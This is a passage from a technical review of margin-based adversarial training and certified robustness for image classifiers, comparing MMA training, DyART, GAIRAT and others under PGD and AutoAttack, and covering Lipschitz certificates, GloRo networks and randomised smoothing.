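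The attack did work on an undefended network of another design, LeNet, whose accuracy fell to 22.6% at 2.0, close to the 22.8% for Ding and colleagues' undefended LeNet5. The results for defended LeNets differ more. At 2.0, Wu and Yu report 87.5% for PGD training and 93.1% for their regulariser, while none of the fixed-budget networks that Ding and colleagues trained exceeded 72.7%. The validity of a test on one network is little evidence that it is valid on another, because a defence can change how informative the gradients are.

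The shape of the CIFAR-10 curves is also a reason for caution. Between budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, the PGD-trained network lost 7.4 points, the undefended one 1.3 and Deep Defense 0.5. It is more plausible that the attack stopped making progress than that almost no image under Deep Defense has a margin between 0.3 and 0.4 while more than half have margins above 0.4. Deep Defense's lead at 0.4 may therefore reflect a weakness of the attack rather than larger margins. The comparison at 0.1 is more trustworthy because all four curves are still falling steeply there.

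More iterations can expose some of these failures. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) found that the l2 robustness of published networks from Madry and colleagues kept falling as attacks ran longer, whereas networks built to limit how fast their outputs can change held steady beyond 10,000 iterations on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Its explanation is that adversarial training may leave nearby adversarial examples in place and only make them harder to find.

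### MMA training on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they trained most of their networks themselves, with the same design and schedule. They attacked each CIFAR-10 network with ten runs of 100-step PGD, five using the cross-entropy loss and five using a logit-margin loss. They also tested each image with 250 perturbations made to attack 25 other networks. They counted an image as robust only if all 260 attempts failed.

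The table gives robust accuracy at five l2 budgets. Where MMA training has two random seeds, it shows the first.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed ε = 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Fixed ε = 1.0 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% |
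| Fixed ε = 2.5 | 65.2% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 65.9% | 45.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 82.1% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| DDN training | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 16.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

At a budget of 0.5, every defence in the table except the one with a fixed ε of 2.5 scores between 64% and 67%. The best result in the full set of experiments, 67.3%, came from ordinary adversarial training with a budget that rose gradually to 1.0. Two MMA networks that differ only in random seed can score 0.6 points apart, so most of the differences at this budget are too small to rank the defences.

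The benefit of MMA training is easier to see in the balance between accuracy and robustness. With a cap of 1, it matches the robust accuracy of training with a fixed ε of 1.0 at a perturbation budget of 0.5, and it classifies about five percentage points more clean images correctly. However, training with a fixed ε of 0.5 gives slightly better clean accuracy than MMA training, and its robust accuracy at the same budget is only about half a point lower.

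A fairer comparison holds clean accuracy constant. Linear interpolation between the results for fixed budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 gives the robust accuracy that adversarial training would probably achieve at an MMA network's clean accuracy. The differences in robust accuracy, averaged over both seeds, are as follows.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA with d_max = 1, against the line | +0.8 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
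| MMA with d_max = 2, against the line | −0.8 | +2.1 | +4.5 | +3.9 |

The line is only an estimate, because nobody trained the networks in between. Still, MMA training has no consistent advantage at 0.5, and gains between one and five points at larger budgets. The gains are probably small because a fixed ε of 0.5 or 1.0 is already close to many of the margins. The median margins of these two networks are 0.76 and 0.91, so choosing a separate radius for each image changes many radii only moderately.

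A single MMA network also did about as well as a committee of five adversarially trained networks, one for each test budget, that voted on every image. The committee classified 85.6% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 63.0% at 0.5. MMA training with a cap of 2 reached 84.2% and 65.9%. At larger budgets the two were within 0.6 percentage points. Ding and colleagues caution that their attacks on the committee may have been too weak, in which case its true robustness is lower.

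The results at small budgets depend less on the choice of attack than those at large budgets. For MMA training with a cap of 3, perturbations made for other networks lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 points at a budget of 0.5 and by 4.2 points at 2.0. When training omitted the loss on clean images, the reduction at 2.0 was 11.5 points. The Carlini and Wagner attack gives results consistent with those of PGD. For the network with a cap of 3, the area under the PGD curve up to a budget of 2.5 is 1.02, and the average margin found by the Carlini and Wagner attack, which also includes margins beyond 2.5, is 1.09.

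### MNIST: a larger average, a smaller gain

On MNIST, MMA training can raise the average margin while making a network less robust to small perturbations. Increasing the cap from 2 to 6 raised the average margin from 2.15 to 2.76, and the robust accuracies show which images benefited.

| Training | Clean | ε = 1.0 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 | ε = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 86.6% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
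| Fixed ε = 1.0 | 99.3% | 95.1% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed ε = 2.0 | 98.8% | 94.8% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Fixed ε = 4.0 | 93.4% | 82.3% | 66.3% | 43.4% | 12.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 99.3% | 95.6% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| MMA, d_max = 4 | 98.7% | 93.9% | 74.0% | 39.3% | 5.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 6 | 98.3% | 93.2% | 72.6% | 38.8% | 8.7% |
| DDN training | 99.0% | 95.7% | 77.7% | 25.4% | 1.9% |

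Raising the cap from 2 to 6 lowered robust accuracy at 1.0 by 2.4 points and increased it at 3.0 by almost 33 points. The average grew because images that were already safe at 1.0 moved further from the boundary, while a few others became vulnerable or were misclassified even without a perturbation.

MMA training with a cap of 2 looks better than training with a fixed budget of 1.0 at every test budget up to 3.0, for the same clean accuracy. But the improvement is only half a point at a test budget of 1.0, compared with 21.5 points at 2.0. Even ordinary training leaves 86.6% of the images safe at 1.0, so no defence can improve on it much there.

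At very large budgets, adversarial training overtakes MMA training. At a test budget of 3.0, training with a fixed budget of 4.0 reached a robust accuracy of 43.4%, and gradually raising the training budget reached 43.7%. Ding and colleagues quote about 44.5%, which matches their results when perturbations made for other networks are excluded. Their MMA networks levelled off at about 40%. The higher robust accuracy from adversarial training came with a loss of roughly five points of clean accuracy.

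### Objective, network size and training data

DDN training has the best results in the MNIST table at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, and on CIFAR-10 it slightly outperforms MMA training with a cap of 1 at most budgets. These comparisons do not isolate the training method, because Ding and colleagues downloaded the DDN networks from Rony and colleagues, and both are larger than their own. The CIFAR-10 network also has 28 layers but is 2.5 times as wide, which gives it about six times as many weights, since the number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width. It also had 200 epochs of ordinary training first. A lead of one or two points could easily come from these differences.

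Claims about DDN training also depend on the choice of competitor. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats Rony and colleagues' finding that their defence beat PGD adversarial training at every budget on both data sets. They compared it with the defence of Madry and colleagues, who trained their published networks against l∞ perturbations. The claim does not hold against Ding and colleagues' networks, which were trained on l2 perturbations. At a CIFAR-10 budget of 1.0, training with a fixed ε of 1.0 gives 46.1% accuracy and DDN training gives 39.0%, although the DDN network has higher clean accuracy.

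Training against l∞ perturbations helps somewhat against l2 attacks. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) trained a convolutional network with l∞ PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The l2 distance to the boundary grew for a large share of both the training and the test images. A comparison with such a network therefore measures both the effect of the margin objective and the effect of matching the training norm to the test norm.

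The clearest evidence on the effect of the objective alone comes from Ding and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 networks. They are all wide residual networks with 28 layers and a width factor of 4, trained on the same 45,000 images without extra data. Longer training brought no improvement. At a budget of 0.5, changing only the objective changed robust accuracy by a percentage point or two, except with the unsuitably large fixed budgets.

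Differences between whole systems are much larger. The best l2 network in the RobustBench tables cited earlier reaches 84.97% at the same budget, about 18 points above anything in Ding and colleagues' experiments. The network in Scionis and colleagues' comparison that trained only on l∞ perturbations reached 71.1%, also higher than every MMA network, even though MMA training used the l2 norm. A network can therefore gain far more robustness at 0.5 than Ding and colleagues obtained by replacing a fixed budget with each image's own margin. However, these networks can differ in size, training data and procedure all at once, so their scores do not measure how much any single ingredient contributes.

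## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

A defence can seem to gain a few points of robust accuracy because the attack failed, even if the decision boundary has not moved. Stronger attacks barely changed MMA training's result at an l2 budget of 0.5. Against l∞ perturbations, though, they erased its advantage over adversarial training, and robust accuracy fell to zero with the simpler loss on the linearised distance. DyART kept a small lead.

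### How an attack can fail

Large logits can saturate the loss. For two classes with a score gap g, the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is roughly e^(−g). At a gap of 11 it is about 0.00002, which does not hinder an l∞ attack because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the gap to 110, and the factor rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic.

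The CIFAR-10 defence on which Croce and Hein demonstrated this effect was a margin defence. Atzmon and colleagues had designed it to increase the distance from each image to a point on the boundary, though Xu and colleagues note that this is not the nearest point. Atzmon and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, close to the 40.22% under AutoAttack, so they had avoided the overestimate of 79.67% produced by cross-entropy PGD.

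A loss can also be nearly flat without being saturated, as in MMA training without the loss on clean images. Ding and colleagues detected this by computing the logit margin at nine points between each image and a failed PGD perturbation of it at 8/255. The curves were flatter than those of an adversarially trained network.

A large gradient can still lead an attack away from an adversarial example. Suppose a one-dimensional input starts at t = 0 and the attacker may move it by up to 0.6 in either direction. The score gap is 1 + t to the left of 0 and 1 + t − 6t² to the right. The gap reaches zero at t = 0.5, and moving the input further right changes the prediction. But at t = 0 the gap decreases to the left, so PGD moves the input to t = −0.6, where the gap is still 0.4, and fails. PGD would succeed from a random start to the right of t = 1/12, which is why evaluators restart their attacks.

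AutoAttack counters these failures by combining different methods. Its version of PGD, called APGD, halves the step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far. One variant, APGD-CE, uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −(f_y − highest rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

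The loss is a ratio, so multiplying all logits by ten leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which targets nine wrong classes in turn. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, is also necessary. On one network whose scores jump abruptly as the input changes, FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, found no adversarial examples and left robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as clean accuracy. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

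### Adding DyART's components one at a time

Brooks and colleagues started from Elsayed and colleagues' loss on the linearised distance and added parts of DyART to see which mattered. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network smaller than those in the original papers, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested it at an l∞ budget of 8/255. For each variant they tried several training settings and kept two networks, one with the best clean accuracy on validation images and one with the best accuracy under APGD-CE. The table shows the networks chosen for accuracy under APGD-CE.

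| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised distance | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Distance measured by FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| Distance measured by FAB to the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
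| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Here λ is the weight of the margin term relative to the cross-entropy loss. The network that looks most robust under APGD-CE has almost no robustness at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for nearly every image, so nearly every margin is at most 8/255. Almost all of the 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE therefore comes from images where that attack failed to find a perturbation that exists.

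Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss improve robustness, that a more accurate margin estimate may not, and that an accurate gradient of the margin helps a great deal. The AutoAttack scores support only the conclusion about the gradient. The other conclusions rest on differences in APGD-CE scores between networks that AutoAttack defeated almost completely, which may just reflect how badly APGD-CE failed.

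Even the conclusion about the gradient is less certain than the jump from 0% to 33.24% makes it seem. The DyART network with the best clean accuracy, 84.89%, scored 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. It was trained with the same formula for the margin's gradient, so the formula alone does not guarantee robustness. Brooks and colleagues may also have put the simpler loss at a disadvantage by choosing the network with the highest APGD-CE score. This favours networks on which APGD-CE fails, and a network with a lower score might have had larger margins.

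The experiment covers one small network, one norm and one budget. A defence that raised every margin from 1/255 to 6/255 would still score 0% at 8/255, so the simpler loss may have moved the boundary despite scoring 0%. Brooks and colleagues did not train VGG-16 with ordinary adversarial training, so it is hard to judge whether 33.24% is a good result for a network of this size. Xu and colleagues obtained 54.69% with DyART on a much larger network, with 85.55% clean accuracy.

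### Could larger logits explain the gap?

The constant denominator in the simpler loss may explain the gap between APGD-CE and AutoAttack. This is an inference from the formula, and Brooks and colleagues do not propose it.

Suppose all of an image's logits grow by 1%. The score gap and its slope both grow by 1%, so the linearised distance stays the same. But the update holds the slope fixed, so it counts the change as a 1% increase in distance. At the next step the program recomputes the slope and the estimate returns to its old value, which leaves the same incentive to scale up the logits. The hinge never removes this incentive, because the distance never reaches its target.

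Larger logits also lower the ordinary cross-entropy for correctly classified images, but only slightly once the gap is large. For two classes and a gap of 20, raising the logits by 1% lowers the cross-entropy by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. For an image at a linearised distance of 4/255, the same increase appears to lower the margin term by 0.004 when λ = 25, whatever the size of the gap, and by 0.15 with the exponential loss and λ = 1,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the growth of the logits to some extent.

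The explanation fits the two networks trained with the exponential loss. Raising λ from 25 to 1,000 almost doubled the APGD-CE score but left the AutoAttack score near zero, as expected if the larger weight had mainly inflated the logits. It also fits why the two scores agree closely for the more robust DyART network, since DyART evaluates its gradient at the boundary, where larger logits do little to reduce the loss.

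However, it does not easily explain the other DyART network, which lost almost all of its APGD-CE score under AutoAttack. Flat or misleading gradients could have caused that failure, and perhaps some of the others. To test directly whether saturation is the cause, one could divide each network's logits by a constant and rerun APGD-CE. If it is, the score should fall towards zero.

### MMA training's own checks

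Ding and colleagues tested their networks more thoroughly than most. Their l∞ tests on CIFAR-10, like their l2 tests, used ten PGD runs on every image and 310 perturbations made for 31 other networks.

These transferred perturbations caused the drops described earlier for the networks with a cap of 32/255. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell 7.4 points without the loss on clean images, from 53.7% to 46.3%, and 3.0 points with it, from 50.2% to 47.2%. On MNIST the drops were close to zero, so Ding and colleagues attribute the larger drops partly to the data.

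Ding and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. With 2,048 samples per step for 100 steps, it found no adversarial example where PGD had failed. They took this as a sign that gradient masking probably did not explain their networks' robustness. But the test was not very sensitive, because they ran SPSA on only 100 images. For the network with the clean loss, one would expect only about three of these to be images on which transferred perturbations could fool the network and PGD could not.

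### MMA training under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein later tested the same MMA network, trained with the clean loss and a cap of 32/255. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%. The individual attacks' scores suggest a reason, especially when compared with those for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

| Attack at 8/255 | MMA training | Adversarial training |
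|---|---|---|
| None | 84.36% | 87.14% |
| APGD-CE | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| APGD with DLR, no target class | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| APGD with DLR, nine target classes | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| FAB, no target class | 47.18% | 45.41% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

The MMA network leads under every untargeted attack but trails under both targeted ones. Saturation cannot be the main cause, because the untargeted DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits and still left accuracy at 50.26%. The untargeted attacks probably moved towards a class whose boundary was too far away and missed a class with a nearer boundary.

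MMA training also searches for the boundary without a fixed target class. If this search failed in the same way during training, the training would have pushed back the parts of the boundary that untargeted attacks find and neglected others. This would explain why the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks is 8.5 points for the MMA network and 1.8 for the adversarially trained one, though nobody has tested this by training with a targeted search. The adversarially trained network is also larger, so the table does not isolate the effect of the objective.

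The l2 results dropped much less under stronger attacks. For the MMA network with a cap of 1, robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 was 66.18% in Ding and colleagues' tests and 66.09% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of Rony and colleagues' DDN network fell from 67.6% to 66.44%. Adding target classes to the DLR attack lowered the MMA network's accuracy by only a further 0.4 points. But Croce and Hein tested these networks only at 0.5, so MMA training's gains at larger l2 budgets have not been tested as thoroughly.

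### Rescaling GAIRAT's logits

GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that become misclassified after few PGD steps, initially looked much better than adversarial training. At an l∞ budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, its published score under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues re-examined the method by multiplying the logits inside the attack by constants from 0.01 to 100.

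With a rescaling factor of 10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell to 43.89%. A longer attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, reduced it to 43.27%. On the adversarially trained network, the same factor made PGD weaker, and robust accuracy was 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 small steps without rescaling had barely lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have revealed the problem.

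Hitaj and colleagues compare their result with Croce and Hein's, but they rescaled the logits in the opposite direction. Croce and Hein divided large logits to stop the gradient from vanishing, whereas GAIRAT's network became easier to attack when its logits were larger. This may be because the cross-entropy gradient weights the rival classes by their predicted probabilities, which are nearly equal when the logits are close together.

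Suppose the leading rival has a logit of 0.8 and eight other rivals have logits of 0. The leading rival receives only 22% of the total weight on rivals, so PGD mostly pushes towards classes that are further behind. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the leading rival's share to 99.7%. GAIRAT's logits may have been small enough to spread the attack in this way, although Hitaj and colleagues do not report their size.

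The finding also casts doubt on the claim that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting, a common problem in which adversarially trained networks become less robust on test images late in training while still improving on training images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* bases this claim on a lower error on adversarial test images than under standard adversarial training. Some of that difference could come from weaker attacks on the GAIRAT network.

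### One network design for all the defences

Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare DyART with its competitors, all on a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four l∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
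| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA training | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA training, like GAIRAT, scores below adversarial training at every budget. Its low score is consistent with the 41.44% that Croce and Hein reported for it on a narrower network, so poor tuning by a competitor is a less likely explanation.

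DyART keeps its advantage under AutoAttack, but its lead over adversarial training is smallest at small perturbation budgets. That lead grows from 0.13 points at 2/255, which is within the reported variation, to 1.5 at 8/255 and 4.7 at 16/255. Xu and colleagues attribute DyART's lead over TRADES at small budgets to its emphasis on small margins, but TRADES has a clean accuracy 2.6 points lower, which could account for that lead. Adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as DyART, and DyART's lead over it grows with the budget, whereas an emphasis on small margins should make the lead largest at small budgets.

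On Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255, DyART outperformed adversarial training by 1.6 points and the best competitor, another variant of adversarial training named MART, by 0.2 points. Adding training images had a much larger effect than changing the objective. When Xu and colleagues added images from a generative model to CIFAR-10, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 63.89%.

### What a claim of larger margins should survive

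A single combined score can hide a failed attack, so evaluators need several checks before they credit a defence with larger margins:

- Run AutoAttack at several budgets and publish the score of each component. A wide gap between APGD-CE and the ensemble, such as 49.26% against 0.13%, is a clear sign that the cross-entropy attack has failed.
- Repeat the gradient attacks with the logits both divided and multiplied by a range of constants. Atzmon and colleagues' network required division and GAIRAT's required multiplication.
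- Aim at each wrong class in turn, or at least at the highest-scoring ones. This is what exposed the MMA network.
- Add perturbations made for other networks and a random search that uses no gradients, on far more than 100 images.
- Raise the budget until no classifier could succeed. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves more than that, it is failing. A similar test at a large l2 budget might have explained the undefended MNIST network that kept 87.5% at 2.0.
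- Train the same network with ordinary adversarial training, tune both methods equally, and select the final networks with a strong attack. Selecting them with a weak one favours the networks that it cannot break.

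## Can a large margin be proved?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a margin. A certificate is a proof that the margin is at least some length, which gives a lower bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines certified accuracy at a budget ε as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate proves a margin of at least ε. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

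Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, measured how much Carlini and Wagner's respected attack can overestimate the margin. They computed the exact l2 margins of 12,596 of the 12,630 test images for one network that classifies German traffic signs. The attack overestimated the margin by at least 10% for 2,330 images and by at least 20% for 1,145. Most certificates prove a lower bound that is smaller than the exact margin.

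### The Lipschitz certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of all the logits, and suppose that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ,

with both lengths in the l2 norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a certificate from this. Suppose a perturbation lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b. Both are entries of the change in F, so a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖². The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b, which for a given a² + b² is largest when a = b. Hence

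a + b ≤ √2·L‖δ‖.

The rival cannot overtake the correct class while this is smaller than the original gap. The same holds for every rival, so

margin ≥ (logit margin) / (√2·L).

With a logit margin of 0.3 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the certified l2 radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. That is above 36/255 (about 0.14), the usual budget for certified l2 results on CIFAR-10, but well below 0.5, the usual budget for attacks. Certifying a radius of 0.5 would require a logit margin of about 0.71.

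Methods that inflate other margin estimates do not inflate the certified radius. Multiplying the logits by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the certified radius does not change. Flattening the network near the input does not increase it either. In the earlier one-dimensional example with the score gap 1 − st − (1 − s)t², lowering s to 0.1 raised the linearised distance to 10 while the true margin stayed at 1. The steepest slope within a distance of 1 is then 1.9, which certifies a radius of 1/1.9 = 0.53.

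### What this restores of the SVM

For a linear classifier with two classes and the scores w·x/2 and −w·x/2, the logit margin of a correctly classified input is |w·x| and L is ‖w‖/√2. The certificate is therefore |w·x|/‖w‖, the exact distance that an SVM maximises. An SVM can enlarge the score gap at a fixed ‖w‖, and a network can do the same at a fixed L. If training holds L at 1, every increase in the logit margin increases a guaranteed distance in input space. Stretching one coordinate by 100, as in the earlier feature-space example, no longer helps.

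The loss can then take the SVM's form too. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss,

max(0, √2·L·ε − logit margin),

which is zero once the certificate reaches ε.

Two differences from the SVM remain: training is not a convex problem, and the certificate is usually smaller than the margin. With two classes, the certificate equals the margin if the gradient of the difference between the scores has length 1 all the way to the boundary, because that difference then equals the distance to the boundary.

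Although only the slope near each image matters, a single constant for the whole input space can in principle give equally large certificates on a finite set of points. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. If one classifier has certificates of ε at all the points, based on the slope near each, then another classifier makes the same predictions there and has certificates of ε from a single global constant. The proof places the new boundary halfway between neighbouring points with different labels and lets the score grow linearly with the distance from it. There is enough room because points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. The theorem does not cover new images, and training may never find such a classifier.

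A small Lipschitz constant L reduces accuracy because the network cannot change its scores quickly between similar images of different classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if the trainer demands a large enough radius, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless because it gives every image the same scores.

### Training the constant and the margin together

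Every ordinary convolutional network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but finding a useful bound on it is difficult. The standard method multiplies the constants of the layers. A matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU layer's constant is 1. The resulting bound can be far too large. For example, if one layer stretches only the first coordinate by ten and the next stretches only the second by ten, the bound is 100, although no input change grows by more than a factor of ten.

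Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this matters on a small network for 28 × 28 images. With ordinary training, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. The median certificate was 0.012, and the median perturbation found by attack was 0.97. Better estimation helps somewhat. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, a 2025 method that estimates the constant near each input, gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times that of a trivial bound.

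Lipschitz-margin training changes the network so that its predictions can be certified to a chosen radius c. At each step, it estimates the network's Lipschitz constant L, adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one, and then computes the usual loss. To keep this loss low, the correct class must win by enough to certify c. Training can achieve this by raising the logit margin or lowering L. The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to the batch.

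The median certificate on the small network rose to 1.02, larger than the median perturbation that had fooled the ordinary network. The product of the layer constants was now only about 1.4 times the steepest slope found, so training also made the bound much tighter.

The method did less well on a 16-layer residual network for SVHN house numbers. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack at an l2 budget of 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, but the median certificate was only about 0.03. A version trained to certify larger perturbations reached a median of 0.08, with clean accuracy of 86%. Most of the apparent gain at 0.5 is therefore unproved, and it may be overstated because the attack used 100 iterations and no restarts.

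GloRo networks, the method of Leino and colleagues, put the certificate into the network's output. They add an extra class meaning "not certified", with the score

max over i ≠ j of f_i + (K_i + K_j)ε,

where j is the predicted class and K_i bounds how fast score i can change. This is the most that any rival could gain on the predicted class within the budget. If the predicted class still has the highest score, its certificate is at least ε. The extra class is never the right answer, so ordinary cross-entropy training already penalises short certificates, although a loss modelled on TRADES worked better.

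At a perturbation budget of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, a GloRo network had a certified accuracy of 58.4%, seven percentage points higher than the best earlier deterministic method in the comparison. Its clean accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. On MNIST, at the much larger budget of 1.58, a GloRo network certified 62.8% of the test images.

### Larger linear regions

Croce and colleagues' method uses the linear regions of a ReLU network instead of a Lipschitz constant. A region ends where some hidden unit switches on or off. Let d_D be the linearised distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, and d_B the exact distance to the edge of the input's region. If d_D is at most d_B, the network is linear all the way to the decision boundary, so d_D is the exact margin. Otherwise, no decision boundary lies within d_B, so d_B is a certified lower bound on the margin.

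In ordinary networks the regions are too small for this to prove much. The maximum margin regulariser (MMR) therefore enlarges both distances by adding

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

to the loss, where γ_B and γ_D are the target distances and d_D is negative for a misclassified input. The second term is close to the hinge that Elsayed and colleagues applied to the linearised distance. The first makes that estimate trustworthy over a larger distance.

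In a test on a ten-layer Fashion-MNIST network, the first term hardly changed how robust the network looked under attack, but it made much more of that robustness provable. When training only pushed back the decision boundary, the average perturbation under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 1.15 and the average proven distance was 0.13. With both terms, the figures were 1.18 and 0.68.

For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a small convolutional network and an l2 budget of 0.1. The proofs come from Wong and Kolter's separate verification method, which usually gives slightly stronger guarantees than d_B.

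| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 52.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 74.2% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Wong and Kolter's robust loss | 59.8% | 56.1% | 51.0% |
| MMR | 59.1% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 62.3% | 56.1% | 46.7% |

Adversarial training scored 0% because the verifier failed, which doesn't show that the network is fragile. MMR makes proof possible, but at this budget the MMR network classified fewer images correctly under attack than even the ordinary network, largely because it had lost so much clean accuracy. Wong and Kolter's loss had an advantage in the last column because it directly optimises the quantity their verifier measures.

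### Maximising the radius of a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate for any network by changing how it is used. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If the correct class appears with probability p₁ and the most frequent rival with probability p₂, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues certifies the l2 radius

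(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trains the network to enlarge this radius without using adversarial attacks. Votes cannot be differentiated because they are all-or-nothing, so *MACER* averages the predicted probabilities over 16 noisy copies of each image. The loss is the cross-entropy of that average plus a hinge on the radius of correctly classified images. The hinge also keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

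| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, σ = 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 |
| Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier, σ = 0.25 | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 |
| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 |
| MACER, σ = 1 | 45% | 41% | 38% | 35% | 0.792 |

At σ = 0.25, MACER outperforms adversarial training at radii up to 0.5 and trains in 62 hours instead of 83. In the last row, more noise gives by far the largest average radius but certifies far fewer images at every small radius in the table, which matches a pattern in the attack experiments.

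These certificates hold only with high probability, and only for the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each image. In Leino and colleagues' tests, certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took more than ten hours with smoothing and 0.4 seconds with a GloRo network.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent deterministic methods mostly fix L at 1 by design. A penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality, like Wu and Yu's, comes close to this but gives no strict bound. Brau and colleagues describe two stricter options. One computes each weight matrix from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. The other starts with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and allows only training steps that keep them orthogonal.

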